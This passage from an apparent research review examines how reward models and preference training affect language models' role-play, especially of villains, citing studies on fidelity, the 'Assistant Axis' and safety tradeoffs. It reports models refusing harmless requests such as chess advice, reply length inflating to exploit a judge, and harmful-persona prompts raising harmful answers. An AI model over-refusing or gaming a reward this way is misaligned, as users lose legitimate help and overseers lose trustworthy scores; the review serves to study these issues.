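$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \ne e} \lambda_d\, (g_e \cdot g_d)\Big].$$

The first term always reduces the loss. The second reduces it further when training on the two domains moves the model's parameters in similar directions, and increases it when the directions are opposed. If the conflict is strong enough, training on the pool makes the model worse at $e$ even as its overall loss falls. Su and colleagues infer such conflicts from the accuracy figures and don't report measuring the gradients. The conflicts may be smaller than these figures suggest. The maths specialist scores three points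 higher than the maths-only model even though both were trained only on maths, so differences of that size could come from details of the training runs.

Role-play and safety data could plausibly conflict in this way. A villain's threat may be the preferred reply in a role-play pair, while a similar threat is the rejected reply in a safety pair. A model can rank both pairs correctly only if it uses the prompt to tell which threat is fictional.

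### Merging specialists

The last row of the table shows the alternative that gives *RM-OPD* its name, on-policy distillation. Each specialist first trains alone. A new model, the student, then writes its own assessment of a pair of replies, and the specialist for that domain calculates how probable it would have found each token. For token $j_t$, the training signal is

$$a_t = \log q(j_t) - \log p(j_t),$$

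where $q$ is the specialist's probability and $p$ the student's. Training makes a token more likely when $a_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The student therefore gets a correction at every word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tells it only whether the final verdict was right. The method also evens out the domains' influence, because otherwise the long maths assessments would supply 63% of the tokens.

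The merged model nearly matches the specialists on maths and code and slightly beats the one for safety. In one example relevant to fiction, a user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". The model trained on pooled data prefers a reply that refuses and lectures on sportsmanship, while the merged model prefers the one that gives chess advice. Su and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the merged model gets such requests right. But their written criteria for the safety specialist count refusing a harmless request framed as a game or as fiction as a real failure.

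Creative writing was not one of the training domains, and the results on it were mixed. The merged model ranked the best reply above every alternative in 52.3% of sets, 5.3 points more than the model trained on pooled data. On simple pairs it got 65.0% right, against 67.7% for the pooled model. The percentages are consistent with only 151 sets and 254 pairs. If those were the numbers tested, the models differed by eight sets and seven pairs, and either difference could be chance. The experiment gives no good reason to think that merging specialist models for maths, code and safety helps or harms the judgement of fiction.

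Su and colleagues did not add a specialist in role-play or stories, which would be the obvious next step. RoleRM and StoryReward couldn't serve as teachers in their present form, because they output a score and the method needs the probability of each word in a written assessment. The generative reward model from *HER* fits better, although the student would have to use the same tokenizer.

A role-play specialist would also expose a weakness that Su and colleagues acknowledge. Their method sends each prompt to a single specialist based on its domain label, so the student may miss criteria from the other domains. If a user asks the smuggling captain how to build a bomb, a role-play specialist might reward a vivid, detailed answer, while a safety specialist might reward a refusal that drops the character. The best reply has to satisfy both. Switching between two separate reward models by task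 would have the same problem, since it would still need a rule for choosing which one scores the captain's answer.

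## Do models trained on such rewards play characters worse?

Language models play villains less faithfully than heroes, and a comparison of one model before and after preference training suggests that such training widens the gap. Researchers don't yet know whether a reward model's errors cause any of this. Most studies compare finished models, which differ in much more than their rewards. When researchers trained models against a general LLM judge, role-play scores stayed roughly the same.

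### Four moral levels

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well leading models play characters of different morals. They took scenes from the CoSER dataset of novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is classed as a moral paragon, and the boy king Joffrey Baratheon as a villain. The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene.

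| Level | Description | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragon | Virtuous and altruistic | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Means well, but has faults or uses questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoist | Manipulative, and puts their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4. Villain | Sets out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

An LLM judge lists each way the performance departs from the character and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

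$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest of them and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to go wrong in a longer performance.

In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of a paranoid king, Erawan. The judge took 4 points off GLM-4.6's Maeve for one reckless provocation. It took 5 points off Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve for giving away vital information and 3 more for open rage. If we assume, for illustration, that each Maeve spoke six times, GLM-4.6 would score 3.5 and Claude 1.4.

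Most of the fall comes between levels 2 and 3, where the characters become selfish. The models play cruel characters only slightly worse than selfish ones. The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character. Reasoning before replying didn't help either. Seven models that can reply with or without reasoning averaged 2.59 on villains without it and 2.57 with it.

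Yi and colleagues observe that models often replace subtle manipulation with crude aggression. In Claude's version of the scene, Maeve and Erawan end up in a shouting match. An assistant-style prior would be expected to produce polite rogues instead, since rewarding a model for courtesy would be unlikely to make its characters shout.

### Is safety training to blame?

Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to safety alignment, the training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. Part of their evidence is that characters with negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) characters had the highest penalties. Training a model to be honest might well make it worse at portraying deceit.

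But these differences are small, and some of the figures don't fit the pattern. Loyalty is a positive trait, yet loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43 and loyal villains 3.74, both above the 3.39 for manipulative villains. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's 1.89. Something besides these traits must affect the penalty substantially, perhaps the scene or how much the model already knows about the character.

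The other evidence is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains but second on Arena. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.02, or virtually no relationship. All of these models do well on Arena, though, so a wider range of models might show a link.

Yi and colleagues interpret Claude's low rank as evidence that strongly aligned models are the worst affected. But they didn't measure alignment, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below Claude Opus 4.1. Villains may also be harder to write for reasons unrelated to safety, because a schemer has to hide one plan behind another. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show that the reward model is the cause.

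No one seems to have published scores for later models on this benchmark. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in *RoleCDE* on a different task, in which the model must choose between its role's values and ethical ones. GPT-4.1 chose the role's values in 59% of dilemmas and GPT-5.1 in 25%. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 51% and its successor V3.2 in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest figure of the 17 models, at 13%.

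These figures suggest that newer models are not necessarily more willing to act on a role's values, but the figures are a poor measure of role-play. GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the ethical ones. For example, one role is a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a minor breach that could delay an urgent shipment. An officer who reports it is arguably acting in character.

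### One model before and after preference training

The best evidence on cause comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* by Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026). They prepared profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and kept the profiles in the two groups similar in length and detail. Five open models all played the immoral characters worse, by 5.9 to 9.2 points in scenes with several characters. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

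The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the profiles to check that morality itself mattered. Turning moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, while turning immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting probably lowers the score somewhat by itself, because an edited profile may be less coherent. If it does so equally in both directions, morality accounts for a change of about 13 points and rewriting for a loss of about 9.

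Jun and colleagues then tested three versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The first had only learned to imitate good answers. The second had also learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). The third had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to tasks such as maths problems.

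| Training so far | Moral, overall | Immoral, overall | Gap | Moral, fidelity | Immoral, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Imitation and DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Imitation, DPO and RLVR | 26.8 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

(The paper prints 4.53 for the first gap, but its own averages differ by 4.33.)

DPO raised the model's overall score for playing immoral characters, mainly because the stories became more natural and engaging. But fidelity, which measures how well the performance reflects the character's profile, rose slightly for moral characters and fell by almost half for immoral ones. RLVR recovered very little of that loss.

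One would expect this result if the preference data favoured benign replies. But it comes from a single model, and the researchers tested whether each gap was larger than chance, not whether the gap had grown. The gap also existed before DPO, so preference training can't be the whole cause. DPO uses no separate reward model, so the result concerns preference data in general rather than the errors of a particular reward model.

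A bias in the judge, GPT-4o, could also produce a gap if it simply liked good characters more. Jun and colleagues have a good answer to this, which comes from their remedy. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the full profile ($z_{\text{full}}$) and once with the immoral parts removed ($z_{\text{clean}}$). The method then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}}).$$

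With $\alpha = 1$, fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. A judge biased against immoral characters would have lowered these scores. The gains required no retraining, so the models could already play immoral characters more faithfully than they did by default.

### Training against a general judge

*CPO* describes a more direct test of what happens when a general evaluator supplies the reward. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on role-play and stories, then trained them by reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge scored each reply alone in one version and a group of replies together in the other.

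| Model | Before | Replies scored alone | Replies scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |

These average CharacterEval scores barely change. In a blind comparison, people also preferred the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on group scores to the version before reinforcement learning. So training with a general judge doesn't necessarily make role-play worse, at least when the judge's instructions are about role-play. The experiment didn't include a version trained against a role-play reward model, which might have done better.

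The same training shows how quickly a model can pick up a fault in the reward. The researchers subtracted points from replies longer than 68 tokens, with the penalty growing up to a limit of 128. Without the penalty, the average reply reached the preset limit within a few steps. Under such training, a model playing a smuggler who is supposed to speak briefly would soon give long replies.

A model that becomes more long-winded may appear to improve at role-play, because automated evaluators may reward the extra words, as *CPO* acknowledges. A Qwen model trained by DPO on pairs chosen by the same judge also wrote replies of about 128 tokens, and it scored 3.47 on CharacterEval, higher than any version in the table.

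Preference training can also improve role-play when the preference pairs come from role-play. In *PersonaArena* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,228 examples raised Qwen3-8B's scores by an average of 22% on the project's own measures, and adding 665 preference pairs brought the total gain to 28%. But training on role-play data doesn't always improve scores on other tests. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports that three models fine-tuned for role-play scored 2.84 to 2.87 on CharacterEval, against 3.09 for the untrained baseline. A model can therefore get worse at playing characters without being rewarded for sounding like an assistant.

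### Rewards that check only the answer

Training that uses no preference data can still weaken a persona slightly. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school maths problems in different ways, then measured how consistently each copy kept to an assigned persona, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Persona consistency | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
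| None | 3.19 | 83.5 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 2.53 | 75.8 |
| Imitating solutions rewritten in a persona's style | 3.31 | 78.7 |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 86.1 |
| RLVR with persona prompts (PerMix-RLVR) | 3.41 | 86.4 |

A maths checker has no opinion on tone, so it may seem odd that RLVR affects personas. Oh and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which each answer has a style $s$, and some styles lead to correct answers more often. Write $\mu(s,x)$ for the chance that style $s$ gets problem $x$ right, and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy then gives each style a probability

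$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\big].$$

Suppose a model uses a formal style and a childlike style equally often, and answers correctly 80% of the time in the formal style and 40% of the time in the childlike one (invented figures). Training with $\beta = 0.5$ reduces the childlike style's share from 50% to 37%, only because the model gets fewer answers right in that style.

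The measured drop, from 3.19 to 3.06, is small and could be noise. Training on plain solutions to imitate did much more harm, so the problem may be narrow training in general rather than reinforcement learning. A comparison between two finished models also suggests that RLVR harms role-play, but it is weaker evidence because the models differ in much more than RLVR. When both had to solve maths problems as a kindergartener, a judge found Llama 3.1 8B more childlike than the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50% of cases and less childlike in 33%.

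PerMix-RLVR's remedy is to put a randomly chosen persona in front of each maths problem while still rewarding only correct answers. The model stayed in character more consistently than it had at the start, although the reward never depended on it. This suggests that the prompts a model sees in training can matter as much as what the reward measures.

### The pull of the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside trained models for the role they play by default. The researchers, from the MATS research programme, Anthropic and the University of Oxford, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed the role. They then subtracted the average for all the fully played roles from the average for the model's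 ordinary answers. They called the resulting direction in the model's internal space the "Assistant Axis".

This axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Evaluators and tutors are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts near the other.

Pushing a model along the axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a large language model. When pushed away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made it talk about praying to the god of the code. So the default role keeps models from fully taking on some characters, but weakening it too much doesn't improve their acting.

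The study gives two reasons not to blame reward models for all of this. The main directions along which roles differ were nearly identical in Gemma before and after its assistant training, so much of that structure comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues also conclude that later training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. Models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompts assigned a harmful persona, but at most 4.5% of the time when the same questions came without one. Because "later training" covers several methods, the study can't isolate any reward model's contribution.

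Distance from the Assistant also can't by itself explain why models play villains badly. In Qwen, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. If only distance mattered, models should play angels as badly as demons.

Lu and colleagues propose keeping a model's activity within the Assistant's normal range. In their tests, this cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on maths, knowledge, instruction following or emotional intelligence. They didn't measure its effect on ordinary role-play, where the limit could make characters sound more like the Assistant.

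### What better villains cost

Training a model to play villains faithfully can make it less safe. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogues and raised the share spoken by villains from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. With each step, the model improved at role knowledge, role style and negative social behaviour, but its safety scores for offensiveness and for unfairness and bias fell.

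The fall in safety scores is a warning, but the scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often the model would hurt a real user. One of the role-play measures also gives higher scores for villainous behaviour, so more villain dialogue would almost certainly raise it.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two replies from the Joker. In one, he gives detailed instructions for making a bomb, and in the other he explains his philosophy and motives, which is what a reader wants from a villain. A reward model should penalize only the first. Some reward models give their best score to a flat refusal when a request is doubtful, and such a model would discourage both replies.

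Their remedy trains the model to predict a safety score and a role-play score before it replies, and to favour safety when the user's request is close to the villain's crimes. They report better safety with little loss of role-play quality. But their safety reward model receives only the user's message and the reply, not the character's description, so it has no direct information about whether a threat suits the character.

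Training can improve both role-play and safety. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that got better at role-play in its target domain after role-play training that also taught it to refuse high-risk requests. Its safety score on adversarial prompts rose from 42.5 to 73.5, but it became much worse at general agent tasks.

Jun and colleagues' decoding method also improved fidelity much more than it reduced safety. With the method, an automated safety filter flagged only 0.69% of the lines Qwen3-8B wrote for immoral characters, up from 0.30% without it. But the filter checked one line at a time in conversations between models, so it would miss a character who gradually wins over a vulnerable user.

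### Training one model two ways

To show that a reward model causes worse role-play, researchers would have to train the same language model against two different reward models and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison with people as blind judges. People preferred StoryReward's choices in the best-of-16 test, but that test involved no further training.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good starting point for a test, because the first Skywork Llama reward model and RoleRM are both built on it and differ mainly in their training data. One copy of Llama would train on Skywork's rewards and another on RoleRM's, using the same prompts, while a third would get no reinforcement learning. If the RoleRM copy played characters better than the Skywork copy, comparing both with the third would show whether Skywork's rewards did harm or only helped less.

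The two trained copies should end up equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Using the same $\beta$ for both wouldn't ensure this, because a reward model with more spread-out scores moves the copy further at the same $\beta$. Each run should also be repeated with several random seeds and with a length penalty, to separate the effect of long replies from other effects.

People who don't know which copy wrote which dialogue would then choose the better performance in hero and villain scenes. Let $w_h$ and $w_v$ be the shares of hero and villain scenes in which they prefer the RoleRM copy to the Skywork copy. If both shares are well above 50%, the general reward model is worse for role-play of every kind. If only $w_v$ is, the damage is specific to villains. With 400 scenes of each kind, the sampling error would be about 5 percentage points on each share and 7 on the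 difference.

A separate group of raters should mark any reply that could harm someone outside the story. If the RoleRM copy won its villain scenes because its replies contained usable instructions for crimes, the Skywork model's lower scores for those replies would be correct.
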